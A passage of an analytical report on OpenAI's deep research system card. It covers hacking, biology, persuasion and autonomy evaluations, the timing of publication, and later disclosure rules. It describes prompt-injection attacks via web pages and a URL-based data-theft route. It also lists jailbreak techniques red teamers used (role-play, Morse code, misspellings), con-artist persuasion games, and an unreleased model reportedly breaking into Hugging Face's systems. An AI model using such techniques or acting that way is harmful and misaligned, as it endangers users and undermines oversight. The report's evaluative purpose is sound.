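OpenAI measured the model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges. These are competition exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI selected more than 100 public challenges, which involved attacking websites, taking programs apart to find their flaws, and breaking encryption. One of its security experts sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. The model worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools, and made 16 attempts at each challenge.

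The main results use pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts finds the flag. This gives much higher scores than a single attempt would. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 (1 − 0.9¹²). The measure makes sense for security because an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success.

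OpenAI ran the tests with web browsing on and with it off. These are the scores for the model with its safety training:

| Level | Pass@12 without browsing | Pass@12 with browsing |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% |

Both sets of scores met OpenAI's threshold for Medium but not for High. OpenAI's explanation does not include the score for either threshold, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came to High.

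Even without browsing, deep research scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the collegiate challenges. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because o1's score came from an earlier card that used a slightly older set of challenges, and OpenAI thought that score might be too low.

OpenAI described the result as a meaningful advance in abilities that both attackers and defenders can use. It also explained why success in these competitions is not the same as being able to carry out a real attack. A competitor gets one well-defined task and a hint, knows that a vulnerability exists, and risks little by failing. A real attacker has to work out which weaknesses matter and link several vulnerabilities over a long period while evading defences. On that basis, OpenAI did not believe that releasing the model posed a significant risk to the general public.

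OpenAI nevertheless began preparing for a High rating. It planned more challenges, as well as tests that imitate the behaviour of known attackers and a simulated computer network in which a model could attempt a whole operation, such as stealing data or holding it to ransom. It also wrote that "informing the world about these improved cybersecurity capabilities", including through the card, was a necessary part of the preparation. Publishing the card therefore had a protective purpose by the company's own account, but the product had been on sale for 23 days before the card came out.

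### Solutions the model found online

The 70% score on professional challenges is a poor guide to the model's hacking ability because of what testers call contamination. The challenges were public and competitors often post their solutions, so with browsing on, deep research could look up an answer and get credit without hacking.

Contamination was sometimes easy to recognise, as when the model found the flag in a write-up, and sometimes less clear. The model might come across part of a solution or a challenge's source code without looking for it. It might also look for a solution and find only a write-up of a different challenge, which OpenAI thought should not count as contamination.

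OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions. Some challenges no longer had 12 clean attempts, so it compared success rates for a single attempt, known as pass@1, and gave no cleaned-up pass@12 scores. The pass@1 rate fell from 29.6% to 17.7% on the professional challenges, from 56.8% to 39% on the collegiate ones, and from 62.9% to 59.1% on the high-school ones.

After this correction, the model did about equally well with and without browsing, within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that browsing might not meaningfully improve the model's hacking skills and that contamination explained most of the apparent gain. That seems right, although browsing could still provide a benefit too small for the test to detect. The correction may also be slightly too strict, since the model might have solved some of the excluded challenges without the hints.

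The scores without browsing are therefore the better measure, though they may also be contaminated, because the model could have been trained on public solutions. OpenAI said it was important to keep test material out of the training data but reported no separate check for these challenges. The contaminated browsing attempts did not affect the Medium rating, because the model reached that threshold without browsing and stayed below High even with the looked-up solutions included.

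The analysis covers only whether browsing helps the model with problems that have no published answer. A tool that quickly finds published instructions might help someone attacking old software with a well-known flaw a good deal, but OpenAI did not design these tests to measure that.

### Biology

OpenAI rated deep research Medium for chemical and biological threats because it found the model could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat. It also warned that several evaluations showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create such threats. That capability would have meant a High rating, which barred release unless safeguards lowered the rating.

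OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold in the near future. It said it was investing more in safeguards and harder tests, and it encouraged others to prepare for a world where information was much less of an obstacle, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials. Outside experts who had limited use of the model were more reassuring about its current abilities, saying it would not fully enable the average novice.

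This warning was probably the most important new information in the card for the public. Willison, who otherwise wrote mostly about the product's usefulness and its mistakes, called the passage "slightly unsettling" on the day it appeared. The "Medium" rating alone could not have conveyed the warning, because it covers both a model just above Low and one just below High. The warning was also addressed partly to people outside OpenAI, who could not act on it until they had read it.

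The forecast held up fairly well. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that the finished o3 did not reach High in biology and chemistry, according to that model's system card. On 17 July, less than five months after the warning, it released ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with Operator's ability to use websites. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that OpenAI decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI made both judgements under the second version of the Framework, so the threshold may have differed from the one it had in mind in February.

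OpenAI was more confident about radiological and nuclear weapons, believing that deep research could not meaningfully help anyone develop them. But it noted that it had used no classified information and so could not assess some of the steps.

### Persuasion and autonomy

OpenAI used three tests of persuasion. The first drew on posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Human evaluators rated replies by models and by people, but weren't asked to change their own minds. Deep research, like the other models, scored at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile, meaning its reply beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90% of the time.

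The other two were games against GPT-4o. In one, deep research played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which had just received an imaginary $100. It got a payment in 36% of conversations. In the other, it tried to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word without arousing suspicion. It won 24% of the time, compared with 62% for o3-mini.

OpenAI argued that deep research was poorly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow and expensive, and users could run only a few queries. A propagandist would probably prefer a faster tool that wrote shorter text. The argument was sensible for the product as it was in February 2025, but it relied partly on query limits that OpenAI could raise at any time.

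The passage on persuasion has changed since publication. The original version included the sentence "we are only deploying this model in ChatGPT, and not the API", quoted in Tech.co's *What Is OpenAI's New Deep Research Feature?*, and linked that decision to OpenAI's unfinished work on persuasion risks. OpenAI then said the wording was incorrect and that its API decision was separate from its persuasion work, according to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. The current PDF omits the sentence but is still dated 25 February 2025 and does not note the change. OpenAI's later web copy replaces the PDF's list of the product's risks and safeguards with a table of risk thresholds that uses the categories of the April 2025 Framework.

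The autonomy rating came mainly from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model tries to fix real problems reported in open-source software and hidden tests check whether the fixes work. Deep research solved 68% of 477 tasks, with or without browsing, and OpenAI considered this enough for a Medium rating. It did much worse on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions that is closer to the research work that could speed up AI development. It earned at least a bronze medal in 11% of them. OpenAI said it did not give a High rating because of weak results on research tasks.

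### Hostile web pages

In an attack called prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in a web page for the model to read, such as instructions to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain shop. OpenAI identified two kinds of harm. The model might give a wrong answer, or it might reveal something private from the conversation, such as a key that lets a program use an online service.

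OpenAI built a new test with five attacks, such as making the model finish with the word "hacked", advertise a website or insert a random location into its answer. Its published percentages work out as follows when the five attacks are added together:

| Type of test | Successful attacks before mitigation | Successful attacks after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30 of 986 | 1 of 985 |
| Multimodal (more than text) | 18 of 161 | 1 of 181 |

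The safeguards helped. Before OpenAI added them, the most effective attack, which inserted a random location, worked in 5 of 27 multimodal tests. Afterwards, it was the only attack that succeeded. However, each attack had fewer than 40 multimodal tests, so one that never succeeded in them could still have a true success rate of several per cent. OpenAI also expected some real attacks to be more sophisticated than the ones it tested.

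All five attacks tried to alter the model's answer, and none tried to steal data. OpenAI guarded against theft by preventing deep research from constructing its own web addresses. Otherwise, an attacker could get the model to visit an address containing the user's private data, which the site's owner could then read. The restriction blocks an obvious route for theft, but OpenAI published no figures on how well it worked.

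In one autonomy test, models had to reproduce changes that OpenAI employees had made to the company's internal code. OpenAI ran deep research on this test only with browsing off, because it was concerned that the code might leak onto the internet. Pro subscribers had been able to attach files to deep research since 2 February. The precaution doesn't show that the product leaked anything, but a business deciding what to attach would have wanted to know about it and the risk behind it.

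### Personal data and harmful requests

Details about a private person that seem harmless on separate websites can be dangerous when combined, and deep research was very good at combining them. OpenAI updated its policies on personal data, trained the model on new examples and added a blocklist. It then tested how well the model followed the policies, with 1.0 as a perfect score.

The released version scored 0.96 on 55 handwritten cases and 0.98 on 200 computer-generated ones. A version that OpenAI labelled "rails free", apparently meaning without these protections, scored 0.69 and 0.78. A score of 0.96 would mean about two failures in the 55 handwritten cases. OpenAI did not describe the failures, so they could have been trivial or as serious as revealing a home address.

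On harmful requests in general, deep research performed about as well as OpenAI's other models. It avoided unsafe answers 97% of the time on the standard test and 89% on a harder one. On a set of known jailbreaks it scored 93%, between GPT-4o's 89% and o1's 99%. External red teamers got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms, deliberate misspellings and Morse code. One red teamer used the product to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

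OpenAI also had red teamers look for risky advice, such as help with planning an attack, and rank the answers of different models by safety. They ranked deep research as safer than GPT-4o 59% of the time, and o3-mini as safer than deep research about 55% of the time. However, deep research did better than o3-mini on an automated test that OpenAI made from the same conversations, giving safe answers 67% of the time compared with 61%. Deep research's failure rate of one in three shows that persistent users could get answers OpenAI considered unsafe, but it is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see them, because the red teamers were trying to provoke unsafe behaviour.

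### Invented facts

PersonQA, the test for invented facts, consists of questions about people in 18 categories. Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is how often it makes something up.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| o1 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| o3-mini | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Deep research | 0.86 | 0.13 |

OpenAI said the figure of 0.13 was too high because some of the test's answers were out of date. For example, the model might correctly name more of a celebrity's children than the answer key listed. OpenAI did not calculate a corrected rate.

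The launch post's claim of a notably lower rate fits the comparison with GPT-4o well, but it fits the comparison with o3-mini less well because that difference is only two percentage points before any correction. Deep research's main advantage over o3-mini was that it answered far more questions correctly.

Short questions about people are also an imperfect test of a product that writes long reports. Willison pointed out that a reader can catch most invented facts by checking the references, but cannot easily notice an important fact that the searches missed. OpenAI did not publish a test for such omissions.

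A test of social bias gave some support to the launch post's warning that deep research often failed to convey uncertainty. When a question had a clear answer, the model was right 95% of the time. When it was ambiguous and the correct answer was "unknown", the model was right only 63% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-4o and 96% for o1. OpenAI said this did not necessarily mean that the model stereotyped people more. Its evidence is hard to follow because the card gives two figures for how often the model avoided the stereotyped answer when it did choose somebody, 66% in the text and 34% in the table.

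### Which tests came before the launch

The deep research system card does not date any individual test and includes only a few general statements about the order of events. The GPT-4o card at least gave the months in which OpenAI's red teamers worked.

The system card confirmed that the main testing took place before the Pro launch. It also said that a final round of Preparedness evaluations was run before launch, after which the Safety Advisory Group set the ratings. The four Medium ratings therefore almost certainly existed by 2 February. OpenAI publicly announced the overall rating on 3 February, but no dated public statement independently supports the other facts.

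The main scores for hacking, biology, persuasion and autonomy probably also date from before the launch, since the ratings depended on them. The training against hostile web pages and the new privacy protections probably do too, since OpenAI listed them among its preparations. The dates of the published scores for those safeguards are less certain, because OpenAI could have repeated or extended the tests after the launch.

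OpenAI did not name the "select risks" it tested further between the Pro launch and the wider release. Work from this period may have included the red teamers' rankings for risky advice, the automated test made from their conversations, and the contamination analysis of hacking attempts OpenAI had already recorded. The card does not firmly date any of these before or after 2 February.

OpenAI wrote on the card's web page that the report covers safety work done "prior to releasing deep research", including external red teaming. This makes the order harder to establish because "releasing" is ambiguous. If it refers to the Pro launch, the red teaming was finished by 2 February and the report presumably leaves out the later probing. If it refers to the wider release, the sentence does not help date the testing.

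OpenAI also did not report what the further probing found or whether it led to any changes. It called the version it tested with safeguards the "final launched" model, which suggests that Pro and Plus users had the same model. But the blocklist and abuse monitoring operate outside the model, and OpenAI could have changed them at any time. The personal data figures may therefore describe the protections Plus users received on 25 February rather than those Pro users had at the start.

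## Whether a limited release justifies later publication

OpenAI never gave a full argument for publishing the deep research card after the launch. It called the release limited, said it had already tested the model and appealed to iterative deployment. Its remarks in the card supply most of the missing argument, and the combined case is better than the short statements alone.

The argument that a limited release justifies later publication has four parts. OpenAI tests and approves a model before any customer gets it, so a late card does not mean late testing. A small group of users can do only limited harm, especially while the company monitors them. Their use also reveals problems that testers missed, which improves later tests and the card. Finally, a card written on launch day describes a product that may change within weeks. If these claims are right, the public loses little by waiting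 three weeks and gets a better document.

Much of the argument for publishing later is right, but only the claims about learning from users and about a changing product bear directly on when the system card should appear. The claims about testing and the small audience are reasons to think that the launch was safe, and a company can launch safely and still publish its results that day. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) treats access to a model and the results of its evaluations as separate components of a release, so a company can give everyone the results even if it restricts the model to a few people.

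### Testing that outsiders cannot see

Deep research probably went through its main tests before the launch, as OpenAI wrote in the card, which answers one common complaint about late safety reports. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a report in March 2025, Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared AI companies with makers of cars and planes. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes her as saying that nobody would rush a car to market and "look into the safety aspects later". The comparison is much weaker against a company that tests on time and takes three weeks to write up the results than against one that tests late.

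Customers cannot tell on launch day whether a company has finished its safety tests. Google published a short card for Gemini three weeks late, and Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, could not tell why. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he saw two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its tests, or it might have finished them and decided to hold the results until the full release. Brundage had been similarly unsure about the red teaming of deep research.

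In April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, described system cards as the industry's "main tool for transparency and for describing what safety testing was done". He was commenting on another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, which the company had released without a card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* quotes him and mentions the late deep research card as part of the company's record. Adler also pointed out that no law required these reports, so each company could decide "whether or when" to publish one.

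OpenAI broke no law by waiting, but the public had to take its word for the testing until it published the evidence. OpenAI had itself encouraged people to expect more. Before the British government's 2023 AI summit, according to TechCrunch, it called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

The claim about testing also weakens the case for later publication, because the more complete OpenAI's tests were on 2 February, the less reason it had to withhold the results. If the four ratings were final, OpenAI could have published them in four lines, and if they were not, the model did not yet meet the company's own condition for release.

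The time it takes to write a system card is a decent reason for a delay of a few weeks. Staff have to turn test records into a long report, check the figures and remove anything that would help an attacker. Requiring the full card on launch day might make the testing worse, if people hurried the last evaluations to leave time for writing. However, writing time isn't the reason OpenAI gave, and it would apply equally to a product released to everybody.

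### What the $200 price limited

Brundage accepted the value of iterative deployment but said it did not mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month". Mowshowitz made the same objection in more detail in *We're in Deep Research*. He wrote that people outside the supported countries could perhaps get access with a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and that anyone who ran out of queries could open another account. He concluded that the release was not very limited with respect to "the biggest worries".

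Restricting access can be a safeguard. Solaiman describes gating as a selective process that developers use to block high-risk uses, and notes that a company hosting its own model can cap usage, watch for risky behaviour and cut off users. She warns that users get round these gates by sharing logins or screens, but thinks the gates still do some good. OpenAI capped and monitored usage but did not select its users, since anyone who paid for the Pro plan got access.

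Pro subscribers paid $200 a month for 100 deep research queries, and Plus subscribers later got 10 for their $20. Leaving aside everything else in the subscriptions, a customer who used the full allowance paid $2 a query on either plan. The price therefore restricted how many queries one account could run, and a Pro account could run ten times as many as a Plus account. OpenAI later raised the Pro limit to 120, which cut the Pro price to about $1.67 a query and let a Pro account run twelve times as many.

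Somebody who wants 100 queries in a month pays $200 for either one Pro account or ten Plus accounts, although ten accounts are more trouble to run and more likely to attract attention. Somebody who wants a single query pays $20 on Plus and $200 on Pro. Keeping deep research on the Pro plan therefore made the first query ten times more expensive but did nothing to deter a heavy user. One early customer quoted in *We're in Deep Research* expected to use up the month's 100 queries on the first day. At 5 to 30 minutes each, those queries would amount to 8 to 50 hours of automated research.

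How much this matters depends on the risk.

| Risk | Effect of keeping the product on Pro | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced propaganda | Reduces it | A campaign needs volume, and each account produces only 100 slow reports a month |
| Mistakes by ordinary users, such as relying on an invented fact | Reduces the total, but not the risk to each customer | Fewer people use the product, but each can run more queries |
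| Instructions hidden in hostile web pages | Reduces the total, but not the risk to each customer | Every query sends the model to more pages, whatever the plan |
| Assembling a profile of a private person | Reduces it slightly | One or two queries may be enough, and a determined stalker can pay |
| Help with planning an attack | Reduces it slightly | A few good answers may be enough, and $200 is a small part of the cost of a serious attack |

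OpenAI's reasoning in the card fits this pattern, since it cited the query limits for persuasion but not for biology or hacking. A small audience makes monitoring easier because there is less traffic to examine. OpenAI said it was monitoring for misuse related to persuasion and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and tracking high-priority hackers. Those measures could catch someone planning an attack, but they do not depend on the subscription price.

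Mowshowitz had some sympathy for the view that a slow product with tight limits was mostly harmless, and he thought there was an important difference between chatbot and API access. He didn't spell out the difference, but a developer with API access can build deep research into other software and run it in bulk. His answer to whether the product was safe was "I mean, probably. But how would you know?" He was more worried about precedent. If OpenAI skipped the card under the pressure of early 2025, he expected it to behave worse when the stakes and pressure were higher.

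Restricting access lowers the total harm that a product can do, but it does not reduce the risk to an individual subscriber deciding whether to upload a confidential contract. This is the main weakness in the argument that a small audience justifies publishing a system card later. A Pro user probably needs the card more than a Plus user does, because the Pro user has ten times as many chances to run into a problem.

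Saahil Gupta's Change.org petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, made a similar point less carefully. Gupta started it after OpenAI extended Pro access to Europe on 5 February, and he asked whether the company assumed that Pro users there posed no risks. He wanted the card at once, along with extra safeguards, continuing public reports on new risks and a separate risk assessment for each subscription plan. He also asked whether OpenAI had financial motives for the delay but offered no evidence that it did.

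The petition attracted 15 supporters, too few to show what the public thought. Change.org labels it a victory, but OpenAI published the card on the schedule it had already announced. Gupta's request for an assessment of each plan was still a good idea, because meeting it would have required OpenAI to explain which dangers the Pro limit reduced and by how much, which it has never done publicly.

### Learning from early users

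OpenAI argued in the card that its Preparedness results were only a lower bound on what the model could do, because users might write better prompts, let the model run for longer or combine it with other tools in ways the testers had not tried. OpenAI therefore considered iterative deployment and monitoring necessary for understanding its models. Solaiman supports this part of the argument. She writes that auditors need to examine systems both before and after deployment, because some effects may not be detectable beforehand, and that developers use the time between stages to study harms and improve monitoring. She adds that substantial research of this kind generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

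What a company learns during a limited release is a good reason to expect a better system card later, but a poor reason to have no card in the meantime, because the company can add those findings to a published card. OpenAI could have published the GPT-4o card earlier and added the METR and Apollo results afterward.

There is also little evidence that OpenAI needed customers to finish the deep research card. It could have done its further probing and testing between the Pro and Plus launches without subscribers, and it has not said what, if anything, it learned from Pro users.

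Early users would also be better testers if they knew what the company had already tested. OpenAI's tests of hostile web pages checked only whether the pages could alter the model's answers. If the system card had been available on 2 February, a security researcher with a Pro subscription could have read this and concentrated on data theft instead of guessing what OpenAI had tested.

The delay also affected people testing other models. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had published the o3-mini card only two days before launching deep research, apparently without using deep research in the tests. He thought testers should use it in every future Preparedness evaluation, because a tool that gathers and combines information well might make another model more dangerous. Outside evaluators had the same reason to want to know what it could do. OpenAI wrote at the end of the deep research card that it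 hoped to support "a critically important public conversation" about making very capable AI safe, but people in that conversation had only a paragraph to work with for the first 23 days after launch.

### A product that keeps changing

A company that publishes too early can describe the wrong product. In December 2024, according to TechCrunch, OpenAI drew criticism for a safety report whose benchmark results came from a different version of the model than the one it had deployed. Readers of such a report might rely on a safety score that the deployed version would not achieve, so OpenAI had good reason to avoid a repeat.

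Delaying a system card does not solve the problem, though, because the product may never stop changing. OpenAI said in its *o1 System Card* (2024) that it continuously refined its models as part of iterative deployment. It published the deep research card 23 days after launch and still warned that the production model's exact scores might vary with its final parameters, its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) and other factors.

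A late card can also fail to describe the version that the first customers used. If deep research changed significantly between 2 and 25 February, Pro subscribers spent those weeks using a product that OpenAI never fully documented. Otherwise, OpenAI could have described it at the start. Developers usually handle changing software by putting a version number and date on the documentation and listing later changes.

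### Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google used a similar defence a few weeks after OpenAI, though it suited Google's circumstances much less. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and said the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that documentation was "forthcoming".

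The next day, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no report because this was an "experimental" release. According to TIME's later summary of her reasoning, Google wanted to give the model a limited release, collect feedback and improve it, then publish a card at the production launch describing safety tests it had already done. But days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

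| | Deep research | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2 February 2025 | 25 March 2025 |
| Company's description | "Limited release" | "Experimental" |
| Access before the card | Pro subscribers, at $200 a month | Everyone, including free users |
| When the company said a card would come | When Plus users got access | At the production launch |
| First card | 25 February, after 23 days | 16 April, after 22 days |
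| Contents of the first card | Results for each Preparedness category | A brief section on safety tests |

Google published full results on 28 April, 34 days after the launch, when it expanded its card into a 17-page document with specific evaluations. The document reported significant though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, according to TIME. Google called the charge that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", and told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish a more complete safety report once for each family of models.

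On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne, signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organised the letter. In *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories wrote that the "experimental" label did not release Google from its obligations, and that if anyone on the internet could use a system, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, publish a timeline for future safety reports and name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing each model.

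Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It gave the same assurance in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). But Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release, so the institute's work could not have informed the decision to launch.

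In its background document *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI said that the late report, which didn't mention outside testing, violated the "spirit" of the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. It used the word "explicitly" only for a different failing, Google's refusal to tell reporters whether governments had tested the model. Mowshowitz had said something similar about deep research and the spirit of the commitments. "Spirit" seems the right word for the delay, because the Seoul text gave no date for reports.

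The British government's response was milder. Asked in Parliament about Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark said in July that the government expected all signatories to keep to their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She added that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers.

The two gaps were almost equally long, but OpenAI had the better defence. It restricted access to deep research until it published the card, and it tied the card to an event the public could observe, the release to Plus subscribers. Google's promise depended on when Google decided to stop calling the model experimental, and that label had no effect on who could use it. By that standard, GPT-4o was more like Gemini than like deep research, because OpenAI gave it to free users at once and didn't publish a card for 87 days.

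The parliamentarians' definition would also have covered deep research, because members of the public could buy access. A company cannot avoid the definition by choosing a different label. But it treats a release to a few paying subscribers the same as one to several hundred million free users, so a company might see less reason to start small.

### What a company can publish before the full card

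One compromise is to give governments the results privately before publishing them. The Seoul signatories promised to share with their home governments details they could not publish. The US and British AI safety institutes had evaluated a version of OpenAI's o1 before its deployment, though OpenAI left their results out of the model's system card.

Official testers can sometimes run tests that a company cannot. OpenAI wrote in the deep research card that a comprehensive nuclear evaluation would require the US Department of Energy, because the company had no access to classified information. But private disclosure does not help customers decide how to use a product or independent researchers check its maker's claims. The public also cannot know that a private disclosure happened unless the company says so, and Google took months to give a clear answer about Gemini.

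A provisional card would help those readers more. The company would publish what it had on launch day, mark unfinished sections and add to the document later. Google came close to this with two versions of the Gemini card, published 12 days apart, but the first was already three weeks late. OpenAI also added a section on API safeguards to the already published card for its later model GPT-5.5 on 24 April 2026, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes GPT-5.5 system card*.

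A company could publish an incomplete system card, take credit for being prompt and never finish it. Readers also need a dated list of changes. The deep research card has none, even though OpenAI removed a sentence from it.

The easiest option is to publish a one-page summary at launch. For deep research, it could have listed each category's rating, the tests already done and still to come, the main known weaknesses and a date for the full card. OpenAI's 3 February paragraph contained a little of this. Adding the first Medium rating for cybersecurity and the warning about biological threats would have taken a few more sentences, and OpenAI probably had the results behind both before the launch. Outsiders could not have checked the ratings without the full results, but they would have known what to ask about and what to prepare for.

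The promised date matters as much as the summary. A fixed limit, such as 30 days, would give staff time to write the card without rushing the tests, and would stop a company from extending a limited release indefinitely. OpenAI's card for deep research and Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would both have met that limit. The GPT-4o card, which OpenAI promised without giving a date, would have missed it by eight weeks.

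## Rules written since April 2025 on when a safety report is due

When OpenAI launched deep research, neither its own policy nor its voluntary commitments set a date for the system card. OpenAI has since rewritten the policy, and the European Union and California have introduced rules on safety reports for the most capable models. Only California's rules clearly require a company to publish its report by the day its first customers get access. If that law had applied in February 2025, publishing the card 23 days after launch would probably have broken it, provided the model was large enough to be covered.

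### OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework

OpenAI issued the second version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April, seven weeks after the deep research card. In it, the company promises to release information about its test results "for major deployments", including the scope of the testing, the results for each category of risk and its reasons for going ahead. If a model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this, for example to protect intellectual property.

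This is a firmer promise than the first version contained, but it sets no deadline and doesn't define "major." The Framework is more specific about which releases OpenAI must test. These include every frontier model it plans to offer outside the company, any agent that substantially advances the state of the art, and existing models to which it adds significant new features. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. But the Framework doesn't classify every release that needs testing as "major," so OpenAI could test a product and then decide it was too minor for a public report.

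The second version of the Framework drops the first one's definition of deployment and uses the word for both internal and external use. It lists staged rollout as a possible safeguard under the heading "Trust-based Access", along with identity checks, limits on use and established customer relationships. A Pro-first launch could therefore count towards the case that a product is safe to release. A high subscription price is not on the list, and the Framework does not link the stages of a rollout to the safety report's publication date.

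Enforcement is internal, with no role for customers or governments. Employees can report suspected violations, and OpenAI promises to investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms them. A committee of the board oversees the process.

The second version of the Framework also changed what a system card has to contain. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept only High and Critical, because the lower two had not affected its decisions in practice. It also removed persuasion from the Framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics. Under these rules, OpenAI could have reported that deep research was below High for cybersecurity, and the rating would not have shown that it was the first model to reach Medium. Readers would have had to find the change in the test scores or the discussion of them.

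### What OpenAI meant by "with each frontier model release"

In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI came closer to naming a date by saying it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". The Decoder took this to mean that OpenAI would release its reports alongside each launch, which is the natural reading.

But OpenAI said it would do so just as it had for six earlier products, including GPT-4o and deep research. GPT-4o's card came 87 days after launch, so if OpenAI counts that as publishing "with" the release, it has committed to very little about timing. OpenAI may have meant only that each of the six had a card. It may also have considered the Plus rollout the real release of deep research, although that would not explain GPT-4o. OpenAI could have used the announcement to admit that two of the cards were late or to say that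 later ones would be on time, but it did neither.

### The revision promised in August 2026

OpenAI promised to review the second version of the Framework at least once a year, but did not promise to change it or publish the outcome. It also said it expected to update the Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Shortly before, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)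 described the work as a rewrite already under way.

The changes OpenAI announced that day concerned the security of its research systems and how it monitors and trains its models. It promised to share more of what it learned but set no deadline for system cards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Framework by the end of that month, so the April 2025 wording on disclosure still applied.

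### The European code: a report for the regulator

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and they can use its Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can meet the Act's requirements in other ways. OpenAI has accepted the code, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible for following it.

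Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of general-purpose models. The third, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), covers only the most advanced models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. It applies to these models "and not AI systems". Deep research was a system that combined a model with a browser, a programming tool and a set of filters. The report would therefore have been due on the early version of o3 that ran inside it. The added risks of browsing would matter to the extent that they affected the risk from that model.

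Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report explaining how they identified, analysed and reduced the risks. According to the law firm BCLP, they must give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, before placing the model on the market. A company could meet this deadline without publishing anything for its customers.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies with the European code and California's law. The framework says that OpenAI records its risk assessments in a model report and also publishes details "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". This is OpenAI's clearest statement about timing, and it does not distinguish between subscription tiers. However, it allows OpenAI to publish something other than a system card.

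OpenAI also says it would update a report if further training materially changed what the model could do, if a new use or integration materially increased the risk, or after a serious incident. For its most capable models, it will consider every six months whether an update is necessary. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A new product built on an already released model therefore might or might not lead to a revised report for the AI Office.

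The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require access to a model or order a recall. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The original deep research model is one of these, but the later date matters little in practice because OpenAI had moved the product to GPT-5.2 by February 2026.

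### California's SB 53: publication by launch day

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. In *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and that the public needed "timely and accurate information".

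By the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must have published a transparency report on its website. The same goes for an older model that it has substantially modified. Every frontier developer has to give some basic facts, including the model's release date, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. A large developer, meaning one whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must add summaries of four things:

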